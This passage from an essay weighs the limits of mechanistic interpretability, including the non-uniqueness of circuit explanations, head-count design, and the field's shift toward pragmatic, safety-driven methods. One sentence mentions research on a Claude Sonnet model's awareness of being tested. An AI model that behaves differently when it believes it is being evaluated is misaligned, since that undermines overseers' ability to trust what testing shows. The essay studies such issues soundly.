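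The principle and the compressibility argument are more compatible than they seem. If people could understand most of a model's behaviour but not the rare cases, the weak form would be true and Hendrycks and Hiscott would still be right about safety. Even the strong form allows very long explanations. An explanation a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model would be a gigabyte of text, which would take more than a year of nonstop reading at an ordinary speed.

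Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that Google DeepMind scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. They conclude that interpretability has had almost no returns, and recommend a top-down approach that studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead. Their verdict is more reasonable if only tools that beat simpler ones count as returns, but it is too harsh if explanations count too, since researchers used the account of induction to predict correctly what smeared keys would do.

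### Explaining a model and explaining its design

Even a unique, complete and short explanation of a trained model would not show why the model should have eight heads instead of four, because the explanation would describe only one set of weights. Justifying a design requires comparing the model with others, most of which nobody has built.

The two-head circuit for XOR illustrates the difference. In a layer that has no feed-forward part and answers at the equals sign, no single head can compute XOR, so both heads are necessary. If a layer with a feed-forward part had learned the same circuit and left its neurons unused, a researcher would find the same two heads doing the same things, and removing either one would still cause errors. But this layer wouldn't need a second head, because one head and two neurons could compute XOR with different weights.

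Ablating a head tests whether a model can do without it when the remaining weights stay fixed, but a claim about design must also hold when those weights change. A theorem can cover all possible weights, as the XOR proof does in ruling out any single head, whatever its width. Controlled training covers only the weights that training reaches, but those are the ones that matter for a practical design.

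In a long-context experiment, Tokui and colleagues trained models with different numbers and widths of attention heads and found signs that fewer, wider heads retrieve better. Someone who had only the model with narrow heads could have described every retrieval head in it perfectly without learning this. Testing head count properly at the scale of a leading model would take many full training runs, so developers usually compare shapes in small models and hope that the ranking holds.

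If a trained layer were storing nearly as many relations as it can hold, that would be a reason to give the next model more heads. Adler argues that nobody can count those relations in practice. They overlap in shared subspaces, and what a head does depends on the context. A large attention weight doesn't prove that a token affected the answer, and circuit tracing still misses parts of the computation that determines where a head attends.

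Even a perfect count would give only the number of relations in use, and the layer may have room for many more. Adler could measure capacity in his experiments because he chose both the relations and the shape of the layer.

The same difficulty makes Adler's theory hard to test on existing models. He notes that it fits the large number of narrow heads in GPT-3, and he interprets removable heads as spare capacity. But if removing heads had badly damaged the models, the theory could have explained that too, since it would imply that the layers were full. Without an independent count of the relations, we can't tell from pruning results whether the theory explains the number of heads.

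### How the field has responded

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), written by 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profit groups, says the research aims to monitor AI systems for dangerous reasoning, edit their mechanisms, predict how they will act in new situations, improve training and inference, and extract knowledge that people don't yet have. By its definition, someone understands a network's decisions if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal, such as designing a better network. The paper concludes that the field still has "considerable distance" to go on most of these aims.

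Under this definition, non-uniqueness has practical consequences. Both small circuits in the XOR example correctly predict the model's output on every input, but an engineer who deleted $v_1$ because they believed only $v_2$ and $v_4$ mattered would break the model. Having rival explanations is harmless when predicting ordinary behaviour but dangerous when editing the model, so tests of an explanation should resemble its intended use.

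Google DeepMind's interpretability team went further and moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, as it reported in a late 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on proxy tasks, smaller tasks with a clear result that stand in for the real goal. It argues that researchers should try the simplest methods first, including prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop something more complex only when those fail. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited work at Anthropic on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, where simple steering of activations had worked better than complex methods. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably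 dead, because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

The case for this change doesn't depend on proving that full understanding is impossible. If powerful AI systems arrive soon, a partial method that demonstrably helps would be more useful than a complete one that comes too late. Regular tests on real tasks also protect researchers from explanations that only look convincing. A commenter on the same post objected that the uses of the most important breakthroughs are almost impossible to foresee, and that Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world. The team leaves room for curiosity-driven work, but recommends setting a time limit and checking the result on a proxy task.

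Cammarata's audits of single neurons in October 2026 renewed optimism about the older goal. He had left this line of research pessimistic, but now thinks that understanding neural networks may be far more tractable than people assumed, possibly soon, with AI agents doing much of the analysis. If the audits hold up in other models, they will strengthen the case that alien concepts are rare, at least among neurons, and give researchers clearer parts from which to build circuits. But a task could still have several working circuits, even if every neuron in them were clear. Researchers would also still need a proof, or a trained model with half as many heads, to know whether that many would have been enough.
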